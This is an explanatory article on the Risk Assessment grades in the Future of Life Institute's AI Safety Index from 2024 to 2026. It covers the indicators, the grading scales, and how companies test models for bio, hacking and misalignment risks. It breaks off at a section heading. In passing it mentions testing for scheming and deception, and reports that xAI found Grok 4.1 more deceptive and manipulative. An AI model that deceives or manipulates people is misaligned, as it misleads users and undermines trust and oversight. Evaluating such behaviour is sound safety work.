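# Risk assessment grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, 2024–2026

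## How the index grades risk assessment

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI has published four editions, in December 2024, July 2025 (Summer 2025), December 2025 (Winter 2025) and July 2026 (Summer 2026). In each edition, a panel of outside experts gave every company a letter grade in six domains. The Summer 2026 domains are Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing.

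FLI has its own position on AI. Time's coverage of the first edition mentioned the institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause on large-scale model training and drew 30,000 signatures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes the institute's long record of urging aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. A panel made up mostly of academics assigns the grades, but FLI picks the panel, gathers the evidence and supplies the grading scale.

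The Risk Assessment domain covers how a company tests whether its models could help cause serious harm, and what it lets outsiders check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the full report of the Summer 2026 edition, limits the domain to "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". Promises about future testing belong under Safety Frameworks, so a company with a good policy but weak tests should do better there than in Risk Assessment. The tests are those run on each company's flagship model at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Summer 2026. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which companies report a model's tests and safeguards.

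### The six indicators

FLI collects evidence on six practices in this domain, which it calls indicators. The six have been the same since Summer 2025, and the definitions here follow the Summer 2026 report. Three of the indicators concern tests that the company runs or organises itself.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. FLI's priority areas are biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, AI systems that improve themselves, and deception or other signs of goals the developer did not intend. The indicator measures whether the company ran such tests systematically before releasing the model. It focuses on public release because companies disclose too little about internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company, often before its public release).

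A weak result on such a test may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, with more computing time per question, software tools, better prompts, and extra training for the task. Testers may also use a helpful-only model, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. FLI's second indicator assesses how clearly a company explains these techniques, so it rewards disclosure as well as effort.

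Human uplift trials are controlled studies that measure how much better people perform a hazardous or related task with AI help than without it, by comparing participants who have that help with others who don't. FLI looks for realistic tasks, participants with relevant expertise, and published methods and findings. It also wants the model tested without its safety filters, so that the study captures the worst case.

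The other three indicators involve people outside the company. Independent review means that outside experts check whether the company reported its own evaluations truthfully, whether the tests were good enough, and whether the results support the company's conclusions. FLI records who the reviewers are, what conflicts of interest they have, how much data they saw, whether they could repeat the tests, and whether their findings are published without redactions.

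In pre-deployment external testing, outsiders test the model before its public release. This differs from independent review, which examines the company's own tests. An outside laboratory could test a model's hacking skills without ever looking at the company's own hacking tests. FLI considers how much the testers covered, how deep their access went, and how independent they were. It breaks independence down into institutional affiliation, choice of method, control over access and freedom to publish. The 2026 survey added questions on financial and other ties.

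Bug bounties reward outsiders who find faults and report them responsibly. The index mainly credits bounties for faults in the model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) or tricks that extract its training data, and gives little credit for bounties on ordinary software bugs.

### From evidence to a letter

FLI starts with public material: system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, interviews, testimony and news reports. It then surveys the companies about matters they tend not to publish. For the Summer 2026 index, FLI emailed the companies 35 questions on April 20, including six on external testing and three on internal deployment. Five of the nine answered.

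The index grades risk assessment largely on what companies choose to say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify these claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so a company that ran excellent tests but did not disclose them would look much like one that ran none.

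All of this goes into a grading sheet, with a table for each indicator and a column for each company. A cell typically reads "Not Mentioned" where FLI found nothing. The sheet also defines each indicator, explains why it matters and describes related rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. A separate summary covers China, where companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments and, according to the sheet, no binding national rule explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI. FLI provides the legal material as context and does not base any grade on it.

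The Summer 2026 panel received the sheets on June 3. Each reviewer who took on the domain gave each company one overall letter grade for it, with optional comments. Reviewers don't grade the indicators separately, and FLI sets no weights. The instructions therefore allow one reviewer to treat the absence of independent review as close to disqualifying and another to focus mainly on the breadth of a company's own tests.

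FLI then converts the letters to numbers and averages them into a domain score. A company's overall score is the equally weighted average of its six domain scores, so Risk Assessment makes up a sixth of it. In the full report of the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic's domain scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63. They average 2.13, which matches the overall score in the report.

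Reviewers also get a description of what each letter should mean. The descriptions have changed since the first edition, as this paraphrase shows.

| Grade | 2024 edition | Summer 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed understanding of all the risks, including how harm could come about and how likely it is, with outside verification | Comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests that are valid, reproducible and independently reviewed; no potential for serious harm |
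| B | Very rigorous tests in every risk area, with state-of-the-art elicitation and outside assurance | Robust tests with good validity and elicitation; limited outside review; serious harms well controlled |
| C | Serious effort with notable limitations | Partial tests, uneven in validity or elicitation; little outside input; serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Too little to gauge the level of risk | Fragmented tests, weak in validity and elicitation; no outside review; serious harms poorly controlled |
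| F | No serious engagement with risk assessment | No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled |

A B became easier to get in one respect, because it required outside assurance in 2024 but requires only limited outside review in 2026. More oddly, every grade description in the 2026 scale now covers how well the company controls serious harms, as distinct from how well it tests for them. Read literally, the scale denies an A to a company that tests a dangerous model superbly, because the model still has the potential for serious harm. FLI keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so it is impossible to tell how literally they apply the scale.

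The wording changed at some point after the first edition. The online summaries of the two 2025 editions mention "fixed" or "absolute" performance standards but do not include the scale.

### What a letter stands for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the grade points of American universities. Its *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of the Summer 2025 edition, gives the first four values as 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and 3.3 for a B+. The scale continues with 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

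Averages can fall between the values assigned to the letters, so turning an average back into a letter needs a further rule. The published scores show that each value is the minimum for its letter. On the web page of the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic's overall score of 2.67 is a C+, although the nearest value is 2.7, a B-. On the same page, 0.98 is a D-, although a D is 1.0.

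All 36 domain scores in the 2024 report fit this rule. Under it, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, a B covers 3.0 to just under 3.3, and an F covers everything below 0.7. By the same rule, OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 in the Summer 2026 report is a C, as shown in the scorecard, not the C+ given in the text.

The score intervals behind the letter grades matter more for Risk Assessment than for the overall grades, because the scorecards show only letters for domains, and a letter gives only a range of possible scores. The 2024 report did include numerical scores for each domain. The overall scores from Winter 2025 show how letters can hide differences between scores. DeepSeek received a D with 1.02, and Alibaba Cloud received a D- with 0.98, only 0.04 lower. xAI also received a D, with 1.17, although its score was 0.15 above DeepSeek's. Above an F, scores with neighbouring letter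 grades can differ by as little as 0.01 or by almost 0.7.

One reviewer can be enough to change a letter grade. In 2024, at least four reviewers graded each domain. With exactly four, one reviewer changing a grade from C to B raises the average by 0.25, most of the range that a typical letter grade covers. With seven, the average rises by about 0.14.

### How the criteria changed between editions

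The editions differ in size and in the people who did the grading.

| Edition | Published | Evidence up to | Companies | Reviewers | Indicators, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | December 11, 2024 | November 27, 2024 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Summer 2025 | July 17, 2025 | June 24, 2025 | 7 | 6 | 33 |
| Winter 2025 | December 2025 | November 8, 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 |
| Summer 2026 | July 2026 | June 3, 2026 | 9 | 7 | 37 |

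Risk Assessment had six indicators in every edition, but the indicators changed. In 2024 they were dangerous-capability evaluations, uplift trials, pre-deployment external testing, access for outside researchers after release, bug bounties, and risk assessments before development. The web page of the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), no longer lists researcher access or pre-development assessments. Elicitation and independent review replaced them.

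The 2024 grading sheet already partly covered elicitation, with a row under dangerous-capability evaluations on whether companies had tested a helpful-only version. Independent review was a bigger addition, because the 2024 sheet had no heading for outside checks on a company's own tests.

The two indicators that FLI dropped had covered practices that some companies could cite in their favor. The 2024 sheet listed Meta's freely available model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under researcher access. It also recorded that Z.ai, a Chinese company that the two earlier editions call Zhipu AI, had reported assessing risks before training its models, including forecasts of dangerous capabilities. From Summer 2025, neither practice had an indicator in this domain. In the Existential Safety domain, however, the Summer 2026 definition of the indicator on support for outside safety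 research includes model access for researchers.

The definitions of the four surviving indicators also changed. In 2024, an uplift trial was any trial with human participants that assessed the added risk from access to a model. The 2026 definition requires a controlled comparison of people working with and without AI. For external testing, the 2024 sheet recorded details such as the testers' names, access, pay and conflicts of interest, while the 2026 sheet makes independence an explicit criterion with four parts.

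The bug-bounty indicator's name changed from "Model" vulnerabilities in Summer 2025 to "System" vulnerabilities in Winter 2025. "System" could include the filters and software around a model as well as the model itself. But the 2026 definition still concentrates on how the AI system behaves and excludes conventional security bugs, so the renaming probably made little difference to what earns credit.

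For the first edition, FLI asked reviewers to grade on an absolute scale, but in the instruction sheet it also told them to hold industry leaders and larger companies to a higher standard. The sheet used colours to mark some of the best and worst performers. In it, FLI also said it would add a third of a grade step to the averages of two smaller companies, xAI and Z.ai. FLI later dropped the bonus for simplicity and reported that this left the ranking of companies unchanged, but the reviewers had already read that the bonus was coming. The Summer 2026 report describes a standard that applies regardless of a company's size or location.

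Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 are the easiest editions to compare by their lists of indicators. Their six risk assessment indicators have the same titles, and the two indicators FLI added to the index in 2026 are both in Current Harms.

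## The grades and what their changes show

The table gives the Risk Assessment grades from all four editions. Numbers in brackets are domain scores, which the full reports of the first two editions include. The scorecards of the later two show only letters. As of mid-November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website listed Summer 2026 as the latest edition.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
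|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.5) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.2) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.10) | C- (1.8) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.50) | D (1.0) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.55) | F (0.35) | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0) | F (0) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

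Most grades rose in Winter 2025 and fell in Summer 2026. Of the seven companies graded in both 2025 editions, six received higher grades in the winter and Meta stayed at a D. Six of the eight companies graded that winter then received lower grades in Summer 2026, while Google DeepMind kept its C+ and Meta rose to a D+. But the Winter 2025 grades were unusually high. No company had a lower letter grade in Summer 2026 than in Summer 2025, and four had a higher one.

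Four of the six companies in the first edition scored lower in Summer 2025, with the largest drops at Z.ai (1.20 points) and Meta (0.50). FLI had replaced two of the six indicators between these editions. The 2024 scores are a poor baseline for Z.ai and Meta because both had some evidence in their favor under the indicators FLI dropped.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition. In 2024 the lowest-scoring of the three was 0.55 points ahead of fourth-placed Z.ai. In Summer 2025 the gap was 0.8 points, with Meta fourth. For each later edition, the letter grades imply a gap of between 0.6 and 1.4 points. FLI's Sabina Nong, quoted in The American Bazaar, saw "two clusters of companies" in the Winter 2025 results. FLI listed risk assessment that winter among the three domains with the largest gaps between the clusters.

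The order within the top group is less clear. In Summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named OpenAI the leader in this domain, although three companies share a C+. The ranking must rest on averages that the scorecard doesn't show, and the three averages are within 0.4 of each other. FLI credits OpenAI with a broader set of tests and a more varied group of outside testers. Two reviewers called its coverage of risks the broadest, while another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous AI research and for scheming. Anthropic led in Winter 2025, when both companies had a B and their averages were therefore less than 0.3 apart.

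### How large the changes were

Each letter grade covers a range of scores, so comparing two grades gives only the smallest and largest possible change in score. The Summer 2025 scores narrow the range of possible changes for the earlier pair of editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up 0.5 to 0.8 | Down 0.3 to 1.0 |
| OpenAI | Up 0.8 to 1.1 | Down 0.3 to 1.0 |
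| Google DeepMind | Up 0.5 to 0.9 | Between down 0.4 and up 0.4 |
| Meta | Up 0 to 0.3 | Up 0 to 0.7 |
| Z.ai | Up 0.95 to 1.35 | Down 0.6 to 1.7 |
| xAI | Up 1.0 to 1.3 | Down 0 to 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | Up 1.0 to 1.3 | Down 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No earlier grade | Down 0.3 to 1.3 |

The fall from B to C+ could reflect a drop in score of anywhere from slightly more than 0.3 to almost a full grade. In a small group, a single reviewer could cause the smallest of these drops. Google DeepMind's score could have changed by more than that while its grade stayed at C+. Between the same two editions, OpenAI's overall score dropped by only 0.03, which was enough to lower its letter grade and give it a downward arrow in FLI's scorecard.

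### Do lower grades mean worse risk assessment?

The Future of Life Institute keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can track how companies' practices change over time. But a fall from B to C+ would show that Anthropic and OpenAI assess risk less well than they used to only if the criteria, reviewers, standard, models and evidence were similar enough in the two editions that a change in company practice was the only plausible explanation.

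The six indicators used as criteria kept their titles, and FLI summarised them in the same words in both reports. However, FLI added survey questions on companies' ties to outside testers, and when it then explained the 2026 grades, it wrote that payment by OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence. A grade can fall because FLI has learned more about an arrangement, even if the arrangement hasn't changed. Payment was already a concern in Winter 2025, when FLI advised Google DeepMind to ensure that it did not select and pay its own evaluators.

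Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, and Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, left the panel after Winter 2025. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in the international governance of technology, joined. According to the Future of Life Institute, Hadfield-Menell had replaced Yoshua Bengio in Summer 2025, when Atoosa Kasirzadeh also paused her work on the panel. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in Winter 2025. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels.

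Six of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers stayed on, but a domain's scores in the two editions may still come from different reviewers. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and in Winter 2025 FLI needed only three reviewers to calculate a domain score. FLI also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't compare the same reviewer's grades in both editions.

A change of graders alone could lower a company's grade. Suppose four people graded Anthropic in Winter 2025. Two gave it a B- (2.7) and two gave it a B+ (3.3), for an average of 3.0, a B. In the next edition, the two who gave a B+ leave, the other two repeat their B-, and one newcomer gives a C+ (2.3). The average falls to 2.57, a C+.

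Anthropic's letter grades rose in four of the five domains other than risk assessment, and its overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66. A panel that had become harsher in general would probably have lowered those other grades too, so something specific to risk assessment seems to have changed. That could still be the mix of people who graded this domain.

FLI describes the standard as absolute, but every grade on the 2026 scale depends on how well a company controls serious harms, so the same tests can deserve a lower grade when the model is more dangerous. Between the two editions, Anthropic's flagship went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its "capture the flag" tests, hacking exercises with a hidden target to find. Once models solve almost every exercise, the tests can no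 longer measure how much further their abilities go. A company that merely repeated its 2025 tests would learn less from them in 2026, and could fairly receive a lower grade even though it had cut nothing.

Grading a company's flagship model adds another difficulty, because the flagship may not be its most capable model. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview on some of the biological and hacking tests in the grading sheet. Anthropic's C+ is therefore mainly a grade for how it tested Opus 4.7, the weaker of the two.

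The evidence available for grading changed as companies started or stopped answering FLI's survey. xAI's grade fell in 2026, when it did not respond after answering all three earlier surveys. Meta had not answered either 2025 survey but did answer in 2026, and its grade rose. Survey participation doesn't explain every change, since Z.ai answered all four surveys and still went from a D+ to an F. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Winter 2025 edition on November 8, so those grades don't cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which all came out after that date but before FLI published the grades.

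So the fall in 2026 is weak evidence that companies assessed risk less well. FLI's own account of the 2026 grades gives little evidence that the three leaders did. FLI credits all three with maintaining documented evaluations, partnerships with outside testers and bug bounties. It also reports serious gaps, including a lack of human uplift trials for the flagship models and almost no independent review, but some of these gaps existed when the grades were higher.

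The rise in Winter 2025 is equally weak evidence of better risk assessment. In Summer 2025 the panel commended Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial on the risk of bioterrorism. In Winter 2025 FLI criticised Anthropic for running no such trial in its latest round of testing, yet Anthropic's score in this domain rose by at least 0.5. FLI also urged the company to move beyond "fragmented, weak-validity, task-based assessments". The 2026 scale uses similar terms to describe a D, but Anthropic received a B in Winter 2025.

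DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to at least 1.0 in Winter 2025, even though FLI was still advising it to set up a risk assessment process and publish system cards and basic evaluations. Reviewers may have credited something outside the six indicators, or they may have been more lenient. The evidence of real progress is better for xAI and Z.ai, because FLI reported that both had disclosed more about how they assess risk.

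Comparisons between companies are more reliable than comparisons of one company's grades over time, because the differences between companies stay the same if a panel marks every company down by the same amount. Anthropic was at least 1.7 points ahead of Meta in Winter 2025 and at most 1.4 ahead in Summer 2026, so Meta narrowed the gap by at least 0.3, wherever the scores fell within the ranges for their letter grades. FLI also reports that Meta ran more internal and external evaluations, so its improvement relative to Anthropic is one of the better supported changes in the table. The same method can't establish that Google DeepMind caught up with Anthropic, because the ranges of possible gaps in the two editions overlap.

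### Objections to the index as a measure

One objection is that the grades reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) largely concedes this, but replies that it chose indicators on which public evidence reveals meaningful differences, and that companies can fill in the gaps through its survey. It also wants the index to encourage transparency. In the first edition, FLI lowered the grades of companies that did not engage with the survey by one step, but only in the transparency domain.

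A company could get a relatively good grade without participating in the survey. OpenAI declined to support the project in 2024 and still tied for second place in Risk Assessment because of what it had published elsewhere. The objection is stronger near the bottom of the table. In 2024 FLI asked companies whether they tested models during training for early signs of dangerous capabilities. Z.ai answered "Not convenient to disclose", while xAI answered that the question did not yet apply because its models were "not frontier". Neither answer gives reviewers evidence of testing, but only xAI's implies that the company wasn't doing the tests.

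A low grade is thus stronger evidence that outsiders know little about a company's testing than that the company did no testing. Poor disclosure still matters, because the public can't rely on tests it doesn't know about.

Another objection is that FLI campaigns on the risks it asks the panel to grade. Its president, Max Tegmark, invited the members of the first panel. When the Summer 2025 edition came out, FLI quoted him as saying that the findings showed self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding safety standards were the only solution. From Winter 2025, the index included an indicator on whether companies had endorsed FLI's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That indicator belongs to Information Sharing, so it has no formal role in the Risk Assessment grade.

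FLI replies that independent experts assign the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and favoured academics over people from industry for this reason. It also publishes the grading sheets so readers can check the evidence. These steps address concerns about financial ties to AI companies better than concerns about shared views, because several panel members are outspoken about AI risk and Revanur leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

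Still, the reviewers' views about AI risk seem unlikely to explain the pattern in the table. An alarmed panel might grade every company severely, which would cast doubt on the level of the grades but not the ranking. That severity would not explain why grades rose in Winter 2025. Reviewers could distort the ranking by favouring companies whose leaders share their concerns, and this cannot be ruled out because individual grades are confidential.

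FLI concedes more to the objection that its norms fit Chinese companies poorly than to any other. In Summer 2025 it called its method "rather Western-centric" because it emphasizes self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also warned that language barriers could affect its assessment of non-English sources. Since Winter 2025 it has given reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese regulation for each domain.

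That summary describes a system that relies more on state supervision than on voluntary publication. National rules require companies to file their algorithms with regulators, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Technical standards are often formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. In 2024 Z.ai reported that 48 of the 50 people in its information security centre worked on content security, and FLI noted that the company shared risk data with the authorities. Even substantial work of this kind can add little to a grade based on indicators that focus on weapons, hacking and deception.

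The rules do much less to fill the gap on the most severe risks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but it doesn't specify which risks to assess, and the rule doesn't apply to models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the possible dangers, but requires testing only for cyberattacks. A national policy framework, which has no legal force, recommends regular safety testing and mentions the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

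In Winter 2025, FLI reported that reviewers had commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires, and no Chinese company received a grade below D in Risk Assessment. In Summer 2026, reviewers again had a regulatory summary, and all three Chinese companies received an F. Mistral, a European company to which this objection doesn't apply, also received an F.

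## Tests for dangerous capabilities and human uplift

The four companies with the highest grades in Summer 2026 all described in detail how they had tested their models, and the four with an F described almost nothing. But for a test score to be evidence of danger, a company first has to name a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and pick a task that represents part of it. The company then has to give the model the tools and prompts needed for its best performance, and compare the model's score with human experts' scores. Finally, it has to set a threshold and tie a decision to whether the model crosses it. A mistake at any step can lead the company to underestimate or overestimate the danger.

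### From a biology test to a decision

TroubleshootingBench is one of seven biology tests that OpenAI ran itself and reported in the system card for GPT-5.5. It tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. A model that can supply this knowledge removes one obstacle for someone planning an attack.

OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write out procedures they had used. Anyone who started from a published procedure had to alter several steps significantly, so that the answers would not already be online. For each of the 52 procedures, the scientists wrote three questions, each with a realistic mistake and the failed result it led to. The model has to find and correct the mistake.

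Twelve other PhD holders took the test for comparison. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold"; only two or three of the twelve scored higher. The card shows GPT-5.5's score only in a chart. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT 5.5* reports a rise from 36% to 50%. The 50% may belong to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power, because the score he gives for a neighbouring test is Pro's.

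OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activates extra safeguards. It had already put the previous model in that class, so the decision did not depend on this test. Harder tests of biological design mattered more for deciding whether GPT-5.5 had reached the next level, "Critical". In one of them, the model must identify which of five similar proteins will bind to a target. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

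That score is oddly low, because a model that named one of the five proteins at random would be right about a fifth of the time. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one was correct, which may explain some of the failures, so the result is weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might reveal more capability. But a high score on TroubleshootingBench does not prove that a model would enable an attack. The test's questions come from experts who describe a failed experiment precisely, whereas a novice may not know what went wrong or what to ask. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and the skill to carry out the advice. The test measures what the model knows, not whether its safeguards would keep that knowledge from the public.

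The human comparison is also less solid than a single percentage makes it look. OpenAI compares models with the 80th-percentile expert here, the median expert on a virology test (22.1%) and a consensus of experts on a test about published procedures (54%). Every model in the card's comparison beat the median expert on the virology test but fell short of the consensus on the procedures test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, notes that the experts in its own comparisons often answer only some of the questions.

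### Which companies test for what

The Future of Life Institute sorted the tests in its Summer 2026 grading sheet into five areas. In this table, "detailed" means the company described its tests, how it ran them and what it concluded about the risk.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
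| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | None found |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | None found |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Limited | Limited | None found | Limited | Limited |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One public benchmark | None found | None found | None found |
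| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The two reviewers who called OpenAI's coverage the broadest must have meant the number of tests within each area, because the sheet lists no manipulation tests for OpenAI. FLI mentioned the same gap as a weakness for Meta.

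Companies with detailed entries still reach their decisions very differently. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on AI research tasks but based its decision instead on how fast its models were improving and on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing the company's researchers. OpenAI relied on tests, including 20 problems that had each delayed its own projects by at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in a public benchmark, leaving out the two that need internet access. Anthropic's evidence may be more relevant, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

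In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, and it advised Meta to do more testing and publish the results. The main change since then is at Meta, which has reported that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm. This shows at least that Meta's tests can produce an unwelcome result. Meta also reported that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

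xAI relied largely on public benchmarks and assigned Grok 4.1 no risk level, although it did report that the model had become more deceptive and manipulative. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its testing. Z.ai reported a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public hacking benchmark, which FLI did not regard as risk assessment. By the table, four of nine companies tested substantively in 2026. That is about the same share as three of seven, because the two companies that joined the index in the meantime, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, reported no such tests.

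The companies also put different amounts of effort into elicitation. Meta gave Muse Spark up to 30 attempts at each hacking exercise and used a helpful-only version in biology. It ran its sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without outside tools, so it treats those results as a lower bound. Anthropic used helpful-only versions in biology and AI research. It also experimented during training with ways to weaken Opus 4.7's hacking skills. This makes elicitation harder to judge, because testers have to find out whether a skill is gone or only suppressed.

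Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse at hacking in Deep Think mode, even though that mode uses more computing time on an answer. In Summer 2025, FLI urged the company to publish results for models without safety guardrails, but the 2026 sheet still doesn't list such a version among its elicitation methods.

### The panel's doubts about validity

In Summer 2025 one reviewer complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that links a test to a risk, and had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic in particular to explain why each test is relevant to a given class of risk.

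OpenAI provides some of this reasoning for GPT-5.5. It justifies the 50% level in the protein test by noting that biological experiments have many steps and errors compound. If a project has five independent steps and no retries, a 50% success rate at each step gives a 3% chance of finishing, while 90% gives 59%. The argument supports a high threshold, though not 50% in particular. OpenAI also says that its general biochemistry tests only correlate with biological risk. It decided beforehand that a jump of 30% would call for a closer look, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 percentage points.

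In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute criticized both Google DeepMind and Anthropic for fragmented tests with weak validity, meaning that the tests do not measure the danger they are supposed to measure. It told Google DeepMind to test under noisier or more adversarial conditions.

The longer tasks in later system cards partly address that criticism. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search widely used software for security flaws in multi-day campaigns. The model found promising leads but never built a complete working attack, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort. Short exercises with a known solution would probably have missed that weakness. GPT-5.5 also passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. A company that looked only at those simulations could have overestimated the model.

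Mowshowitz still found OpenAI's tests "pretty thin". He thought they would reveal a very large jump in ability but might miss a dangerous skill in one narrow area.

In Summer 2026 a reviewer objected to the companies' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and to the lack of discussion of how they choose risks. The reviewer called the prevailing focus out of touch with real risks, "including death". OpenAI's framework covers new risks of severe harm, and it puts biology ahead of chemistry because a biological attack could be worse. This explains the priorities within the framework, but not why it excludes harms that are already happening. OpenAI tests responses about self-harm separately, but Mowshowitz objects that those tests measure whether the model broke a policy, not whether it helped or hurt the user.

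The index is partly responsible for this narrowness. FLI's definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation prioritizes much the same areas, and FLI puts lawsuits over suicides and other deaths under Current Harms. A company that widened its tests to cover such harms might not raise its Risk Assessment grade much.

The Future of Life Institute linked the narrow focus to "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than rivals' even though the products differ only marginally on the largest risks. None of the six indicators covers marketing, so reviewers must have relied on outside knowledge.

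### Which uplift trials count

Human uplift trials test whether people can do more with a model's help, which TroubleshootingBench does not measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Summer 2025 grading sheet, has an entry for only one of the seven companies, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

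With groups that small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, and someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. Anthropic's grade rose the following winter without a new trial, so reviewers either gave such trials little weight or saw enough improvement elsewhere to make up for the lack of one.

The timing of the editions was also unlucky for Anthropic. Neither of the Claude models that the last two panels graded had a trial, but two models released in between did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two biology trials. One of those two tested whether the model could serve as an expert in creative biology. In the other, people with PhD-level expertise tried to work out a demanding virology protocol.

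Under FLI's definition of the domain, which covers the current flagship model, the biology trials of Opus 4.6 should not count for Opus 4.7. But results from a close predecessor are useful if the newer model is only slightly better at the same work. Anthropic reported that the two models were similar in hacking ability, but FLI's biology entry compares Opus 4.7 with Claude Mythos Preview and not directly with Opus 4.6. Partial credit would be reasonable, with more credit if Anthropic showed that the two models perform similarly on ordinary biology tests.

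In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices had used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trial but gives the organisation's name as Active Site. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, confirms that Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, funded the trial together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio and also describes it in *Latest from the FMF*.

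### The trial with 153 novices

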